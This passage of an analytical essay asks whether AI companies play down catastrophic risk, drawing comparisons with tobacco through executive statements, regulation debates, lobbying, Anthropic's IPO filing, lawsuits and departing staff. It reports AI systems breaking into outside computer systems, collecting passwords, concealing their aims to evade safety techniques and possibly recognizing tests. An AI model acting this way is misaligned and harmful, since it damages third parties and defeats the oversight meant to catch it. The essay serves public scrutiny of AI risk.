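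Huang and Zuckerberg have been more consistent. In July 2026 Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that companies were stirring up fear of cyberattacks to sell security products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) quotes a business professor who thought Huang was promoting his own investments but was also a sincere optimist.

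Huang told CBS later that month that leaders who predict disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but said in the same interview that he did not know what their motives were (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He called safety concerns legitimate and wants companies to assign more engineers to safety. His 0% also applies only to 2030. Even so, no evidence about a new technology could justify a probability of exactly zero, so the figure is better understood as a way to end discussion of the risk.

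Zuckerberg provides the clearest hint of the motive Baum had in mind. In 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting, hoping Musk would tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. He may also have thought Musk was wrong. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power would be safe. He also says he can't understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it.

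Andreessen went further than any of the executives in October 2023, when he wrote that blocking AI that would have prevented deaths was "a form of murder". Bezos has said much less about the subject, and he has financial interests on both sides of it, since Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

Short quotations can mislead, because the choice of interview can make the same executive look careless or cautious. Lovely quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. A reader replied with an interview from that February in which Nadella called runaway AI "a real problem" if it happened, and said the answer was to start with uses where people were unquestionably in charge.

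By September 2026 the industry had divided roughly along commercial lines. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, were calling for outside oversight, while Nvidia and companies that release their models for anyone to download opposed it. One would expect this split if commercial interests shaped opinions, but people who fear AI may also be more likely to start a company that keeps its models under its own control.

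### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

Investors and legislators who opposed AI safety laws often said that nobody had yet shown AI was dangerous enough to justify the laws. Few said it was harmless. In the summer of 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed a state AI bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the bill. In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers.

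Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare such demands with the ones that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three unattributed quotations that are difficult to tell apart and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third comes from Lofgren's letter.

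The exercise shows that people use the same words in good and bad causes. It can't show that Lofgren was wrong. The doctor's request for evidence was unreasonable in 1965 because the Surgeon General's committee had already reviewed substantial evidence the year before. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about catastrophes from AI, so asking for it was far more sensible.

Most of the paper is about why the evidence might never arrive if lawmakers wait for it. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a record without accidents can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

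Lawyers advise companies against writing hazards down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help someone suing the company. A company that follows this advice will have fewer damaging files than the tobacco companies did, even if its product is no safer.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what a developer may do with a system, for instance by forbidding its release. *Process* rules govern how the developer works and mostly require documentation. They include requirements to register large models, assess their risks, report accidents and protect employees who report violations. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and cost much less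 if the danger turns out to be small.

There are also good arguments for a high standard of evidence. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, a government that acts on a 10% estimate relies on a number that could as easily have been 0.1%. Acting too early can also do harm. A rule written for an imagined danger may miss the real one, and may be hard to repeal once large companies have adapted to it and small ones have given up.

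Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more limited case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for strong evidence only where policymakers were considering "highly committal" policies, and they also recommended incident reporting and a registry. This is close to what Casper's team wants, though Bommasani's group didn't specify what regulators should do about incident reporting or the registry. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not list these ties. It should have, but anyone can evaluate the article's main argument, and Casper's team accepts a version of it for substantive rules.

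By late 2026 the original demand for evidence had become harder to defend. Companies themselves were reporting that their models had broken into other organizations' computers and could give meaningful help to people trying to build biological weapons. These reports don't establish that extinction is likely, but the 2024 objection that the dangers were purely hypothetical no longer holds. Anyone who still wants to wait should say what further evidence would be enough.

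### What the companies asked legislators to do

The bill Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Lovely, who supported the bill, thought few of the opponents' arguments were sound. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have applied to his company.

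OpenAI's opposition looked odd because Altman had asked the Senate the year before to create an agency to license the most powerful models. The company said such rules should come from the federal government instead of the states. That is consistent with his testimony, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he again favored outside oversight.

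In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI had already asked the White House to protect companies from a patchwork of state laws, while Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so it is mostly what Casper's team would call process rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

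Of the large developers, Anthropic has the record most favorable to regulation, but its own proposal disappointed many safety advocates. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

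A month earlier Huang had said of the companies calling for regulation, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." The clause about state laws gives this accusation some support. Anthropic's warnings may still be sincere, since a company can honestly fear a catastrophe and also want one national law instead of fifty. But a legislator who believed Amodei's estimate would have good reason to ask for more than Anthropic's bill offered. Requiring proof that a catastrophe is imminent is a strict test for a technology whose makers say they may not see the danger coming.

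### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the previous three months and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, so an increase is not surprising.

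These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for. Nvidia also lobbies about limits on selling chips to China, and it disagrees with Anthropic about both those limits and safety rules. The head of an advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but according to the same article, some companies favor more oversight.

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the money went to groups that don't disclose their donors or to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The report names Altman, Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

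The Campaign Legal Center wants to limit money in politics, so it has reason to treat the donors as one industry buying influence. That hides the division that matters most for judging who understates risk. Andreessen's firm and Brockman are the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safety rules. A total that combines these donations overstates how much money is going to oppose regulation. By Gage's count of what the committees had actually spent on the elections, groups that favored safety rules or opposed the industry had spent more.

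Baum was therefore right that money would arrive once regulation threatened profits, but much of it has not been spent on casting doubt on the danger. When Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, its early advertisements criticized his past work for the software company Palantir. A super PAC can defeat a candidate without claiming that AI is safe. The paid influencers who mocked "AI doomers" came closer to the tobacco strategy. The largest difference from tobacco is that at least one AI company has cited the dangers of its own product as a reason to finance candidates who want stricter rules, which no cigarette company ever did.

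### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. In its prospectus, the document that describes the company and its shares to investors, it warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In early September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would handle such a risk. The lawyers began the warning with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)). Investors learn from this that some people at Anthropic are worried, but the wording doesn't commit the company to a view or give a probability. It is much milder than what Amodei says in interviews.

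The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "an unusually candid warning".

American securities law gives companies a strong incentive to write such warnings. A company selling shares to the public must describe the important risks of buying them. If it leaves one out and the shares fall as a result, investors can sue for their losses, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too. Courts are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast that comes with a specific warning.

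Suppose a company thinks an accident has one chance in 1,000 of happening, and that if it happened, investors would recover $20 billion from the company if the prospectus had not mentioned the risk. Leaving the risk out has an expected cost of $20 million. Including it takes a few hours of a lawyer's time and does the company no other harm unless the warning frightens buyers away. Lawyers therefore include almost every risk they can think of, and because buyers know this, the warnings rarely frighten them.

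The section's length is a poor measure of danger for the same reason. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, four and a half times as many as Meta's when Meta went public. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has never suggested that they pose an existential risk, used 50,400 words.

Anthropic had even less choice than most companies about disclosing the risk. Amodei had published his estimate, and in September the head of the company's alignment science team had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. If the prospectus had then omitted the risk, any investor who lost money after an accident could have quoted both statements in court. A company would probably have printed much the same sentence even if its lawyers privately considered extinction absurd.

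Nobody could sue after human extinction, so in practice the sentence protects the company against lawsuits over smaller events. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti, who maintains a register of AI harms, wants the company to publish a second document about risks to everyone else. A prospectus isn't meant to cover those risks, but his point is a good reason not to treat this one as Anthropic's full account of the danger.

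The law doesn't explain everything in the filing. Musk's estimate of the probability of disaster is close to Amodei's, yet Mills reports that no company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes before Anthropic. Part of the difference is that SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellites, but Anthropic's lawyers evidently could have written less.

The filing's specific admissions are more informative than its famous sentence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests, and that one of them had collected passwords and looked at a person's private information. It wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include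 human extinction*). It also said that its safeguards were incomplete and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Boilerplate does not contain details like these, and a false account of past events would expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic had already disclosed some of this in July, when it announced that three models had broken into outside systems.

Anthropic also tries to attract business customers by being the careful company. The State of AI argues that this let Anthropic talk about existential risk with unusually little harm to its business, at least until its officers had to sign a legal document. Signing also seems to have done the company very little harm, since investors went on to buy $81 billion of shares.

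### Actions that cost something

Giving up money or time is better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than issuing a warning that requires no sacrifice. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had led to these decisions.

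The delay will probably do little to protect anyone by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continue at Anthropic, and other developers have not stopped. But the delay's value as evidence of sincerity depends on its cost to Anthropic. Six weeks is a long time in a market where customers switch to whichever model is best, and the company has promised to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, some of it regardless of demand.

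Anthropic also has selfish reasons to delay. Better security protects its most valuable property from thieves, and better filters reduce the chance of a lawsuit. A visible sacrifice helps its reputation with customers and regulators. Outsiders can't easily check how long the training run was delayed, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule. The announcement is still stronger evidence than the prospectus, since no law required it and a company that considered the danger imaginary would have had less reason to accept a delay.

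Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is harder to interpret. He said that the safety situation made it a bad time, and Shontell reports that he would be willing to defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. That promise requires nothing of him until he has to keep it. Postponing a share sale has a cost, but it leaves OpenAI free to keep building, and chief executives put off share sales for many ordinary reasons.

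In mid-September, Zuckerberg argued that competition and the threat of lawsuits already gave companies enough reason to build AI safely, without an agreement to slow down (CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026)). Zuckerberg (2026) added that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to do the same. If his account is accurate, Meta has made a sacrifice too, and its delay was longer than Anthropic's minimum, though holding back a finished product is different from postponing a training run. Meta apparently did this work even though Zuckerberg complains that other people talk too much about doom.

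## What do internal documents and departing staff show about AI companies?

No court has examined a frontier developer's files on catastrophic risk the way Judge Kessler examined the cigarette companies'. The closest parallel is social media litigation, where juries have seen internal documents from Meta and Google, which also build large AI models.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of pages of company documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the government. Some were slides about how Instagram, which the company owns, affected teenagers. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

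Meta replied that the slide made the research sound worse than it was. The figure described girls who already felt bad about their bodies, most of whom said Instagram made no difference or helped. On 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These corrections are fair, and teenagers' opinions about what causes their feelings can't establish the cause. But when Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg about children's mental health in March 2021, he mentioned research showing that social apps can have benefits and left out his own company's less flattering results.

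Meta also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. According to a plaintiffs' court filing made public in November 2025, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked some users in 2020 to give up Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result. The filing quotes one employee who feared that withholding the result would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, which knew cigarettes were bad and did not disclose it.

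Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People in the study knew they had quit Facebook, and bad press about the company could have led them to expect to feel better. This is a real weakness, but Meta's finding was not an isolated one. Economists published a similar experiment the same year, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks also felt slightly better. If Meta distrusted the method, it could also have tried a better one.

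In September 2025 two other former Meta employees told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had blocked or altered research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as young people's safety since 2022. That number doesn't disprove the accusation, because Meta could have approved that many studies and still blocked the most damaging ones.

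Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Senate in 2023 about a gap between the company's internal and published figures on harm. In an internal survey, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Meta's public reports measured how often people viewed posts that broke its rules, which was usually a small fraction of 1%. Both figures may be accurate, but a parent who saw only the published one would have thought the risk much lower.

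### The verdicts of March 2026

A woman identified in court as Kaley, or KGM, sued Meta and Google's YouTube in Los Angeles. She was 20 at the time of the verdict and had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products to be addictive and knew they were harming young people. They showed the jury documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives discussed how to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform.

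The companies answered that nobody could blame an app for complex mental health problems. YouTube's lawyers added that YouTube was closer to television than to social media. By their count, Kaley had averaged about one minute a day on its short videos since 2020, according to Newser's *Meta, YouTube Found Negligent in 'Bellwether' Trial*.

On March 25, 2026, after deliberating for more than a week, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes the claim as a failure to warn users about the risk of addiction. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety and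 requires stronger proof than negligence.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the jury found that Meta had broken state law by failing to protect users from child predators. The state had also accused the company of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

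As in the tobacco trial, the companies could challenge the documents and call their own witnesses. But juries don't explain their decisions as Judge Kessler did, so outsiders can't tell which documents persuaded them. Showing what a company knew about harm takes something like the Nielsen experiment, because a memo about recruiting teenagers shows only what the company wanted. The Los Angeles verdict also concerns one person, though AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) says it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits that will test the same evidence.

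### Lawsuits over chatbots

Similar lawsuits against AI companies have so far produced many accusations but few findings. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to release the model before Google announced a rival.

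OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether he would have lived without it. The allegation about testing most closely resembles the tobacco case, because the company's schedules and emails could confirm or refute it.

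On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Stan (2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits then pending against OpenAI in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Stan also reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Without that protection, more cases may get far enough for lawyers to demand internal files.

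Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, settled with families who blamed it for harm to their children, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. Settling is not an admission that the accusations are true. It also usually keeps the company's files private, so the public may not learn what the company knew.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can disclose what they know without waiting for a lawsuit, unless it costs them too much money. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said speaking out would probably cost a former employee millions of dollars. It believed Jan Leike had accepted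 this loss when he resigned that month as a leader of OpenAI's safety work and explained his reasons.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms. Vox then published 2023 company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. He may have signed without reading them closely, but this is still a rare example of an AI company's own documents casting doubt on its chief executive's public account. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise.

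Such penalties make silence hard to interpret. Suppose 400 people leave a company each year. If 5% of them are frightened by its work, and one in 20 of those says so publicly, outsiders hear one warning a year. If half of them are frightened, but only one in 200 of those speaks publicly because the rest fear losing millions, outsiders still hear one warning a year. We can learn very little about how worried a company's staff are from the number of public warnings unless we also know what they would lose by speaking.

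### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

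The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

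California adopted part of this in SB 53, the 2025 law that also requires large developers to publish safety plans. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they reasonably believe their company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous channel.

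These protections might not cover a researcher who trains models but has no safety duties, and they do not cover posts on social media. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect more kinds of AI workers.

### Research that companies may have held back

Some former OpenAI employees say the company has discouraged unwelcome research. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish work on the risks of human-level AI had felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo had seen the company from inside, but a chilling effect is difficult to verify because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper, so there may be no rejected draft to find.

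Anonymous sources later told WIRED, according to Windows Central, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's damage to the economy and preferred positive ones. If true, this would resemble the selective publication that produces a funding effect. It would also show that the company was willing to hold back bad news, but not whether it had any about extinction.

Leike's complaint is easier to check because in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the team he helped lead, which worked on controlling superintelligence. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him saying when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The Next Web lists other safety groups that the company later closed or reorganized.

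In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving after the company merged its safety and research organizations. The research chief, Mark Chen, said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about new models. The blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had "come down greatly". The memo is good evidence that the company was moving faster and knew that this put more demands on its safety staff, but it includes no estimate of the danger.

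### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the industry after three years of training AI models, mostly at OpenAI. In the post announcing his decision, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

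Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He named nobody and gave no figures. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)).

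Money does not seem to explain the resignation. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he could not profit from making the company sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and his criticism was more likely to lower their value than raise it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His account is still useful evidence of what people at the company say to each other.

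A change to Anthropic's public safety policy gives his prediction some support. In February 2026 the company removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)). It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would dominate the industry. That argument may be right, but it is the same reasoning Coxon described.

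Two people still at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

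Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or clever marketing. Someone who planned the post as marketing would probably have left out the part about having no plan. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher whom Hubinger had managed, vouched for his sincerity. Benton (2026) pointed out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before language models made anyone rich. Benton also wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified".

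Benton had a small interest in being believed, because he was about to join METR, an organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, and he called for more of the independent assessment it does. He also worked on a safety team, where one would expect to find a developer's most frightened employees. Marks's remark about senior staff may have a similar explanation, since many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they were already worried.

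Sincere insiders can also be badly wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that AI was months away from improving itself beyond human control. Employees of an AI developer learn early what its models can do, but their work gives them no special knowledge of whether humanity would survive a superintelligence.

### David Robinson's complaint

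David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, he called its culture "broken". OpenAI releases its products, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes before they cause a disaster.

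OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), the company had recently canceled a model that did badly in safety tests, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These steps were costly, but a critic could reply that OpenAI took them only after its agents had attacked somebody, as one would expect from Robinson's argument.

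Few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether OpenAI's public reports matched its private findings. According to news accounts of his essay, he complained about haste and method, and none of the accounts mentions an accusation that the reports were false. If he had seen the company hide a much more frightening result, he would probably have at least hinted at it, although employees usually remain bound by confidentiality after they leave.

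### Should worried employees leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, thinks more people should follow Coxon and Robinson. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), he argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack.

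Bengio describes his own past as an example of self-deception. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. An AI employee who sells all their shares may therefore still be biased by love of the work.

He also has a reason to want people to quit. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, needs researchers, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His advice could make it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies are doing. Hubinger's post attracted attention partly because he still had his job, and SB 53 relies on employees who notice a danger and report it. If everyone who worries about catastrophe leaves, the people who remain will be less likely to look for warning signs or tell anyone about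 them.

But Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept quiet, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control. Employees who stay after giving up in this way provide little protection.

### Is there a hidden estimate?

No known public document shows that a frontier developer privately believes the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it says. Coxon's remark about private fear comes closest, but it is one person's account of conversations, and it is hard to see how private estimates could be much higher than public ones. In 2025 Amodei told Axios he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That covers more than extinction, so Hubinger's figure of over 10% for extinction alone is roughly in line with what his chief executive had already said in public.

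Private papers from OpenAI's early years also fit its public statements, whereas the cigarette companies' private memos contradicted their advertisements. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out emails among its founders. In one from May 2015, Altman wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and decided the answer was "almost definitely not". He had expressed much the same fear on his public blog three months earlier.

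Other documents raise doubts about Altman's honesty on different subjects. In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, prepared a memo for board members that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo became public through the same lawsuit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman that November, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI soon reinstated him, and a law firm it hired concluded that the board had fired him over a breakdown in trust rather than product safety. These accusations are a good reason to check Altman's assurances about safety procedures, but they don't show that he privately thinks the risk is higher than he says.

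The lack of a damaging document is only mildly reassuring. The worst tobacco memos stayed secret for about 30 years. Lawsuits are unlikely to expose documents about extinction risk, because nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, and lawyers in the chatbot cases will mostly ask for files about suicide and product testing. Employees may also have followed the usual legal advice not to put hazards in writing.

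A hidden gap between internal assessments and public statements is also more likely at a company whose leaders play down the danger than at one whose chief executive already puts it at 25%. Meta is an obvious place to look. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. A few weeks later, Zuckerberg complained in his essay that AI developers talk too much about doom. The letter shows only that some of his researchers are more worried than he sounds, and they said so openly. Meta's internal assessments would show whether staff have told him anything different from what he tells the public.

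## Do independent reviewers and researchers put the risk higher than AI companies do?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that present AI models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that he fears later ones will kill everyone. Because these are separate questions, outsiders might agree with a company about its present models but not about the long run. The evidence on present models is better because a few outsiders have seen confidential company information, while the evidence on the long run is mostly surveys of opinion.

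### What Anthropic claimed about its models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models the company had by mid-July. It rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as "low". The rating in February was "very low", and the company thought the evidence could still support that. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons had also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filtering.

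Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" because it thought its models probably weren't hiding strong abilities, the flaws it knew about would do little harm, and it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also argued that if a model did try something catastrophic inside the company, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. But it said it could be wrong if models recognized tests more often than it thought, or if their abilities changed suddenly as they grew.

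### METR's review of October 2026

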